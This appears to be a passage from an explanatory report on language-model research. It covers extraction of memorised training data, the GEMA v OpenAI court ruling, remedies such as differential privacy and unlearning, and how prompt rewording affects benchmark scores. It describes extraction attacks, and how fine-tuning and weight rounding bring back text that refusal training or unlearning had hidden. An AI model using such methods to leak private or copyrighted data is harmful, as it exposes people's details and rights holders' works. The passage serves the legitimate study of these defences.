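The researchers told all four companies about the results in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day notice period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some systems. All four models are now well behind the current ones, so these figures can't show how much training text today's chatbots would reproduce.

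These results matter more as evidence of what the models retained than as a piracy risk, because few people would spend $120 to extract a novel with errors in it. A chatbot given a novel's first sentence can't produce thousands of consecutive words of the book unless it has memorised them.

### Private information

Most of the recent evidence concerns published text, because the main experiments in all three of these 2026 papers used books or Wikipedia. Only a side experiment by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used personal correspondence, emails from the failed energy company Enron. In larger models, a much greater share of the extractable email text came out word for word. But those emails have been public for years, and researchers use them routinely. The GPT-2 attack is more direct evidence that a model can reveal personal details, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

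The high figures for books probably don't apply to private data. *Harry Potter* appears online many times, both in full and in quotations, while somebody's home address may appear once. An attacker also knows how a famous book begins but may not know what text comes before the address in the training data.

On the other hand, a leaked phone number can do serious harm even though it is only a few tokens long, while 50 words of a novel are worth almost nothing to the person who extracts them. Short strings are poor evidence of memorisation when they are easy to guess, as the Wikipedia test showed. But a phone number is hard to guess, so a short match can be convincing if the tester knows whose number it is. A proper test would compare real phone numbers from the training data with equally plausible ones that were never in it.

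Researchers can publish long extracts from *Frankenstein* so that others can check their work, but they can't responsibly do the same with private messages. This may be one reason there is less evidence about private messages.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely ruled in its favour. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had harmed the songwriters by attributing altered lyrics to them.

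Most importantly, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT, and that memorising them was a reproduction under copyright law, as *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* summarises it. On this view, OpenAI had infringed copyright by holding the lyrics in the model's weights, as well as through any copying in the chatbot's answers. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

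The court drew on the probabilities of individual tokens, which it observed were "often close to 100%" for the memorised text, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If every token had a probability of 0.999, the model would produce a 50-token passage correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

OpenAI argued that its training was covered by the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. The court replied that memorising lyrics leaves a copy in the finished model that serves no further analysis. It accepted that developers can't easily remove text from a trained model, but still held them responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

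Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court misunderstood the technology. He says that a model memorises some text as a by-product of training, and that calling this a reproduction stretches the word far beyond its purpose and undermines the mining exception. The objection is strongest for text that nobody could extract. If all memorisation is copying, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, although most of that text would never appear however often users asked. The objection is weaker for these lyrics if ordinary users could obtain them with a simple request.

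Courts elsewhere have reached different results. In July 2026, the Munich court ruled against the AI music company Suno and compared its model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain the work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. In the United States, two judgments in 2025 found that training on books can be fair use, within limits. But according to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in both cases noted that the authors had no compelling evidence that the models had reproduced their books. Better extraction tests could therefore affect later cases.

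OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. It was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de.

The Munich judges expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify the law in a Hungarian case, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. But in November 2026, the court's adviser in that case, Advocate General Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its Gemini models on the Hungarian publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discussed those questions anyway, but described some of his views on them as provisional. If the court follows his advice, whether a memorised text is legally a copy may have to be settled in another case, possibly GEMA's own.

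## Why do models memorise, and how far do the remedies work?

Language models memorise mostly text that appears many times in their training data, and larger models memorise more of it. Models may need to memorise some of their data to get rare cases right. Developers can reduce memorisation by cleaning the data or by limiting how much a model learns from any one passage. Remedies they apply after training mostly make memorised text harder to extract, but leave much of it in the weights.

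### Repetition, size and context

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured three drivers of memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of base models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They ran the standard extraction test with prompts of different lengths.

All three relationships had roughly the same form:

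share of passages extracted ≈ a + b × log₁₀(x)

Here x is the model's size, the number of times the passage appears in the data, or the number of tokens in the prompt. Multiplying x by ten adds a fixed amount, b. For model size, b was 19 percentage points, so doubling the size added about 6. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the data but often reproduced those that appeared hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent after a 450-token one. Longer prompts reveal more of what the model has already memorised, so an audit that uses short prompts will miss some of it.

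Larger models are also better at guessing. To check for this, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1 per cent of the Pile was extractable from the largest model. Model size alone doesn't determine how much is memorised. A 66-billion-weight model from another family, OPT, which was trained on overlapping data with the duplicates removed, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. The researchers couldn't tell whether better data preparation or different data explained this. *Memorization in Language Models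 through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirmed that memorisation increases with model size and repetition. It also found that, among passages that appeared only a few times, models were less likely to memorise the structurally complex ones.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the total capacity of small models by training them on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing something about them. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens:

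memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − L

The first term is the information in the data. L is the number of bits needed to write the data down with the model's help, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the data. With 64 tokens per string and a vocabulary of 2,048, each string contains 704 bits. The total memorised rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore store about 5,100 of these strings.

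The amount a model can memorise per parameter varies with the data and the training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a different set-up.

Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised most of its data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text with every duplicate removed, the models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones.

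But we can infer very little about a single document from an average. Suppose a 1,000-token letter contains 3,000 bits that nobody could predict from general knowledge of English. That is about a ten-millionth of the model's capacity, so the model has plenty of room for this letter, or for a few thousand famous books. The model could therefore have memorised the letter even though the capacity estimate rules out memorising everything.

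### Could a model do without memorising?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorisation is the price of accuracy on rare cases. His argument concerns programs that learn to label things, such as photographs. He measures how far a program has memorised the label of a training example i by the difference that example made:

memorisation of i = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

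If a program labels a photograph correctly 95 per cent of the time after training on it, but only 10 per cent of the time when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.85 and the program has largely memorised the label.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from 1,000 photographs, most of which show common species. There are also 10 uncommon species, each shown in one in 1,000 of all bird photographs, and 1,000 very rare species, each shown in one in 100,000. An uncommon species has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once in the training set, and a very rare one has a 1 per cent chance. So about 14 species will appear exactly once, about 4 of them uncommon and 10 very rare.

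Learning the names of the 4 uncommon species is worthwhile, because each will turn up again in one of every 1,000 photographs, but learning the other 10 is almost useless. The program has seen each species only once, so it can't tell which 4 are worth learning and has to memorise all 14 to get the benefit.

Feldman proves that each single example a program fails to learn adds, on average, at least τ to its error rate:

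τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

n is the number of training examples, α is how common a category is, and E is an average over the categories. τ is the expected frequency of a category that has appeared exactly once. For the birds it is about 0.00028, so getting all 14 wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. The drop can be much larger when more of the data is rare. In Feldman's own example, with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 categories, the drop is about 7 percentage points, while the best possible program has an error rate of about 15 per cent.

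The argument assumes that rare categories together make up a substantial part of the data, and that the program isn't told in advance how common each one is. It also assumes that training on one example helps with others in the same category, and that the program can't infer the answer from other categories. If it could infer a rare parrot's name from examples of other parrots, it wouldn't need to memorise the name.

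#### From labels to text

Feldman's result is about memorising labels, which are much shorter than paragraphs, so it doesn't show that a language model has to retain whole passages. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended it to predicting the next symbol in a sequence. In the paper's model, sequences come from many small groups, and each sequence mixes useful information about its group with irrelevant detail. A learner that sees only one sequence from a group can't separate the two. Any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy therefore has to store almost everything about many of these single examples, including the irrelevant detail.

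Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification for natural language. Their theorem also concerns how much information the model contains, and doesn't show that anyone could extract it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far such proofs apply to more typical datasets.

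Feldman's argument is convincing for obscure facts, such as the name of a small town's mayor, but much weaker as a justification for copying text word for word. It concerns examples that appear once in the training data, whereas most of the passages that Carlini and colleagues extracted had appeared many times. Some were standard software licences, and reciting one exactly does little for a model's accuracy on anything else. Developers could probably prevent much of this copying with little loss of accuracy.

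### Cleaning the data

The obvious first step is to remove duplicates from the training text. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-weight models trained on the same web text with and without its repeated strings. For passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original text, removing duplicates reduced the share memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. Removing them didn't help with passages that appeared more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that many near copies survived, because a program that looks for exact repeats will miss a copy of a page with a different date or heading.

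Developers also scrub personal details from training data, because a model can't memorise a phone number that isn't there. Google filtered certain personal information out of the data for its Gemma 2 models, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). But Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that simple anonymisation doesn't give enough protection. A program can recognise a phone number by its format, but it will have much more trouble with a paragraph that identifies someone by their job, village and illness.

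### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Let D be a training set, D′ the same set with one unit of data removed, and M the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set S of possible results, and also with D and D′ swapped:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. To provide this protection, the developer caps each unit's influence on every training step and adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

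In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, and described it as the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including a given passage in the training data can raise the chance of a particular output from one in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million.

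The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones packed together. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially cannot supply a fact that appears in only one sequence, but generally can if the fact appears in many. Someone whose address appears on many web pages therefore gets much less protection. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For seven copies, the exponent can rise from 2 to 14 and the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, which is practically no guarantee. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data as one unit where it is clear which data belongs to which user.

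#### Does VaultGemma memorise anything?

Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million of VaultGemma's training passages. It detected no exact or near copies, although it had found some in every earlier Gemma model.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi used a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, with 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model about twice its size. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. They didn't test passages the model had never seen, so some of the 7.6 per cent may be predictable text. But in one case VaultGemma correctly produced the second half of a cryptographic hash, a long string of random-looking characters that no model could guess.

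#### The cost in quality

VaultGemma does much worse than an ordinary model of the same size on most of Google's tests, and is roughly level with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

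Some of the gap may be due to other improvements in Gemma 3, which is a generation newer than the recipe Google used for VaultGemma. But Feldman's argument would predict the very large gap in trivia, because trivia depends on facts that appear rarely.

A model trained with differential privacy may make false claims where it failed to learn the facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products newer than its original training data, and then had it write articles on the same topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7 per cent of its claims about the AI topics were correct. With differential privacy at an ε of 8, the figure was 31.6 per cent, about the same as before any fine-tuning. The private model still wrote full articles, but they contained more false claims. Under private training, the model learned a fact only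 if that fact recurred several times in the data. This is a serious drawback for a hospital that wants to train a model on patients' records, since it needs both privacy and accuracy.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen text from a trained model without training a new one. Typically the developer trains the model further to make the unwanted text less likely, while preserving its performance on everything else. If this really removed the text, it would be a convenient way to comply with laws that let people demand the erasure of their data, but the usual tests check only whether the model still produces that text. As Cooper and colleagues point out, failing to extract a passage is not evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

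Text that a model has unlearned can come back without any attack. Companies often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, and that rounding can cancel the change. For example, if a system stores weights in steps of 0.1, it rounds a weight of 0.52 to 0.5. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.54, the system still rounds it to 0.5.

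*QUAIL* reports that rounding restored more than 80 per cent of the forgotten knowledge in some settings, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier result of up to 83 per cent. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits brought forgotten content back. None of the methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

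Some newer unlearning methods hold up better when the model's weights are rounded. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a score for word-for-word recall of news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 after 4-bit rounding, and the score for books stayed below 1. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery of unlearned material, though rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability. However, rounding is a modest test, and a method that passes it may still fail when someone retrains the model.

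### Refusal training and output blocking

Developers also train chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. Safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, so these refusals hide memorised text without erasing it.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reproduced large parts of the test books, while the instruction-trained model reproduced hardly anything. After the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-trained model on novels by Haruki Murakami, most of the copying of other authors' books came back.

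Fine-tuning also led GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reproduce text from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 copyrighted books. After it, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words, from prompts that contained no passages from the books.

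Those headline percentages overstate the copying, because they count every run of five or more matching words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. For models trained on Murakami and tested on other authors, 77 per cent of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten. For a few books, though, the copying is beyond doubt. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

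Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, drew out long passages about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories drew out almost none. The base models had very probably seen Woolf in pre-training and could not have seen the machine-written stories. This suggests that fine-tuning restored access to text the models already held.

The last defence is output blocking, in which a filter compares the model's output with a collection of protected text and stops it when they match. This can work even after fine-tuning, since Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to its output filters. But a filter that looks for exact matches will miss near copies, and people can run an open-weight model without one. Blocking is also awkward for private data, because the company would need to keep a list of the details it wants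 to protect. It is therefore most useful for protecting well-known published works when the model runs on the company's own servers.

### Would a different kind of model help?

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order and often more than one at a time. It learns to restore words hidden at random, so it is trained less on continuing a long passage from its beginning.

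*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* compared a left-to-right model with a diffusion model. Both had 1.1 billion weights and were trained on the same data, which included a collection of emails. The researchers gave each model the text before each of 3,000 email addresses and counted the addresses it had at least an even chance of producing within 10,000 tries. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model and 16 for the diffusion model.

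The diffusion model produced none when it filled in all the blanks at once, and reached 16 only when it filled them in one by one. The researchers prove that filling in fewer blanks at a time makes an exact copy more likely, provided extra correct context never makes the next word harder to recover. It usually improves the writing too, so a developer may have to choose between better text and less copying.

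The comparison also underestimates how much diffusion models leak, because it gives them only the text before the missing words. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) considers an attacker who has a copy of the training data with the personal details blacked out. Given the text on both sides of each gap, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, filled in 40.5 per cent of the missing email addresses exactly, compared with 16.3 per cent when it saw only the preceding text. A left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9 per cent from the preceding text, and about 50 per cent in a stronger attack that also used the text that followed. The diffusion model was still somewhat safer, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

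Wang and Asokan deliberately trained their models on the same 10,000 emails five times, so these rates are far higher than anyone should expect from a commercial product. Before that training, LLaDA filled in only 1.4 per cent of the addresses, which shows that it wasn't simply guessing them afterwards. Further training on ordinary chatbot conversations reduced its recall of email addresses but had little effect on its recall of phone numbers.

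## How much do answers change when only the wording of a prompt changes?

Rewording a prompt without introducing errors usually changes a model's average score by only a point or two, while typing errors and odd formatting lower it more. But a stable average can hide many changed answers, because after a rewording a model may get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and others right that it had missed. Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured effect comes from the models and how much comes from the scoring method.

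### Which changes keep the meaning?

Studies of prompt sensitivity test several kinds of change, and some are more clearly harmless than others.

| Change | Example | Does the meaning stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and punctuation | Extra line breaks around a question | Yes |
| Order of examples or options | Listing Canberra first instead of third | Yes, unless an option refers to the others, like "all of the above" |
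| Synonyms | "begin" for "start" | Usually, but often not for technical terms |
| Sentence structure | "It was the nurse who called" for "The nurse called" | Usually |
| Typing errors | "captial" for "capital" | Yes, if a reader can still tell what the writer meant |
| Irrelevant additions | A remark about the weather in a maths problem | The right answer stays the same, but the prompt contains more information |

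Whether a synonym works depends on its context. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) notes that "bank" can become "financial institute" when someone deposits money there but not when someone ties up a boat. Small additions can matter too. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an alien creature, and Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the request. But one wording said the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which may have given the model a new idea.

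Careful researchers therefore check that their changes are harmless. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways, including typing errors and deleted words, and found five failures. In some of these, the change had broken up a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 per cent of cases. However, the typing-error test misspells about half the words in a question, far more than most people do.

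### Spread and consistency

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, over a set of equivalent prompts

Suppose model A scores 70, 64 and 58 per cent on three formats of the same test, and model B scores 66, 65 and 64. A's spread is 12 points and B's is 2. A researcher who uses only the first format will find A four points ahead, and one who uses only the third will find B six points ahead. Averaged over all three, B leads by one point. The spread depends on extremes, as expected maximum toxicity does, so it tends to grow as researchers try more prompts.

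A small spread doesn't mean that the answers stayed the same. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 64 right out of 100 in one format, and questions 37 to 100 right in another. It scores 64 per cent both times, so the spread is zero, but 72 of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Consistency measures this directly:

consistency = share of questions with the same verdict, right or wrong, under every prompt

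Here it is only 28 per cent.

Romanou and colleagues use a third measure, brittleness, which is the share of all the variation in a model's results that comes from changing the prompt. If pᵢ is the share of wordings under which the model gets question i right, and p̄ is the average of these shares, then for one test:

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

If a model gets one question right under all four wordings and another right under two of them, the brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67 per cent. Brittleness can be high even when a model is almost perfectly reliable. A model that always gets 99 questions right and gets one more right half the time has a brittleness of about 50 per cent.

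### The early results

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting details in prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, with the largest gap in Llama 2 13B. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million instances, and found that rewording the instructions changed which models ranked highest. Both results appear in Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), along with evidence from Cao and colleagues that larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to wording. In their tests, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 45 points lower on its worst prompt than on its best.

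These gaps are enormous, but they are the worst cases found among old models. Brittlebench is a better guide to more recent ones.

### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, on average across the tests, under the most damaging change of each kind. "Padding" means adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. "Additions" include a persona or an emotional appeal.

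| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered the scores of every model, including the two commercial ones. Of these changes, inserting runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score the most, from 78.6 to 72.2 per cent, while typing errors lowered it by 4.3 points. Padding affected the commercial models' scores much less than those of most open-weight models.

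Paraphrasing made little difference to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that this result may understate the models' sensitivity to wording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have turned awkward questions into standard English. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures probably overstate how much paraphrasing affects it in normal use. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their successors may be less sensitive to wording.

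The headline 21 per cent fall in performance is the worst result in the table, from a small Llama model after the researchers added quotation marks. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, including cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Brittleness was about 50 per cent for most open-weight models and above 25 per cent for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these figures may include some random variation.

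The effect can be much larger when a model has to write a longer answer. On a programming test, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37 to 1 per cent because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. On a set of school maths problems, though, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 54 to 66 per cent when the researchers added material to the prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under three of the most harmful word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

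### Synonyms, sentence structure and model size

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of vocabulary from that of grammar. They tested 23 models on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) and AMEGA (medical cases). A language model rewrote each item twice, once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure, such as passive instead of active.

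| Test | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, %) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because some of the synonyms changed the question. One item asks for Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the rewriting model changed the right answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the theory's name, so a well-informed person might hesitate too. The researchers had told the model to preserve technical terms, but they report no human check that it did. In Brittlebench, where people rated the quality of the paraphrases, swapping words lowered scores by less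 than one point for every model except GPT-5.

The rankings were also fairly stable. Kostić and colleagues compared them using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs of models that swap places is:

(1 − τ) / 2

On MMLU, τ was at least 0.98, so at most about 1 per cent of model pairs swapped order. On SQuAD and AMEGA, it fell as low as 0.87, meaning that 6 to 7 per cent of pairs swapped. That is enough to matter when choosing between two similar models. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD when only the sentence structure changed.

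The effect of model size varied by benchmark. When the researchers substituted synonyms, larger models' scores tended to fall less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. Part of the MMLU pattern probably arises because the smallest models scored so low to begin with. The smallest, with 270 million weights, scored only 13 per cent on the original questions. Among more capable models the pattern is less clear. Qwen3 4B fell by 9.7 points from 66.0, and Qwen3 235B fell by 9.4 from 85.5, so the smaller model lost a larger share of its score. Large models are still sensitive to wording, but these results don't show that size makes them more so.

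### Medical questions

Sensitivity to wording would be especially worrying in medicine, where two doctors may describe the same patient differently. The AMEGA results are somewhat reassuring. When synonyms were used in the prompts, GPT-5 mini's score for following clinical guidelines fell from 39.6 to 37.5 out of 50, and nine of the 23 models lost less than one point. But these average scores don't show whether any single piece of advice became dangerous.

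Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, concludes, more alarmingly, that minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice and produce harmful outputs. The study tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on about 100 questions from a medical exam collection. GPT-3.5's "response rate" fell from 99.2 per cent to 96.1 with new vocabulary and to 94.2 with new sentence structure, and the other models declined by similar amounts. The paper's conclusion appears to treat this rate as accuracy, but the formula counts all valid responses, whether or not they are correct. One of the sample substitutions also changes the meaning of the question by replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The study therefore gives little support to its strongest claims.

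Alkaeed also summarises earlier medical research on the effects of answer order and irrelevant text. Changing the order of the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8 per cent. Adding distracting sentences lowered performance by 20 per cent for a Llama 2 model and 38 per cent for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable.

### The models or the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often treat the option to which a model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model that would have written "The answer is B" may give the bare letter B a low probability and be marked wrong. In other tests, a program searches the response for specific wording and misses correct answers phrased differently.

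Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six tests. They marked the answers by the usual rigid methods and also with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With rigid scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a school science test ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the four open-weight models' rankings under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

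The improvement was smaller on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for those four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics test, an ordinary program that recognised equivalent expressions was as stable as the judge. The instability therefore comes from rigid rules, which a well-designed program can avoid. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the general argument. It found that scoring several phrasings of each answer instead of one narrowed the gaps between a model's scores in different languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on a science test.

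The judge that marks the answers is also a language model, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates how much judges are affected when their own instructions are reworded. But Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with judges from Google and OpenAI, and people who marked a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

In that human check, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on 73 per cent of the questions, and on only 52 per cent of those from GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt has minimal impact, which is true of average accuracy, since gains and losses mostly cancel out. But on more than a quarter of the questions, at least one version of the prompt changed whether the answer was right, which matters to a person who asks only once.

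Rigid marking probably explains some of Brittlebench's results too, because its scoring program accepted only answers inside a special tag. When the prompt included example questions, padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33 to 11 per cent. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on a four-option test, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form. The three word-level changes used in the reasoning experiment lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by only 2.8 in that experiment, which left out questions where the program couldn't find an answer. The comparison is rough, because the two averages seem to weight the tests differently. Answering in the wrong form is still a failure if other software has to read the answer, but it doesn't mean that the model knows less science.

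#### Decisions and opinions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, avoided having to mark answers as right or wrong by studying choices. They asked models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged, for example a dog in a raincoat or a watercolour left out in the rain. Another model paraphrased the 285 scenarios, and the researchers kept the 262 paraphrases that two further models judged equivalent. Across four models, paraphrasing changed the share of answers that put the person or animal first by −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

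This is good evidence that careful paraphrasing doesn't cause a large, general shift, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For one model, Jev 1.13, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. Li and colleagues say that other rewordings might have an effect. Answers could also vary a lot between runs with no rewording at all. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched between the two choices on about 35 per cent of the scenarios when given the same prompt four times.

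Models' political opinions may be less stable. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier research in which some paraphrases of a political statement flipped a model between agreeing and disagreeing. Larger models were generally more consistent but still changed some answers.

#### Different questions, different answers

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured average results over clean paraphrases. Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, reported the worst result in each group of changes and included misspelt and badly spaced text. It also found that clean paraphrases had little effect on most models' average results.

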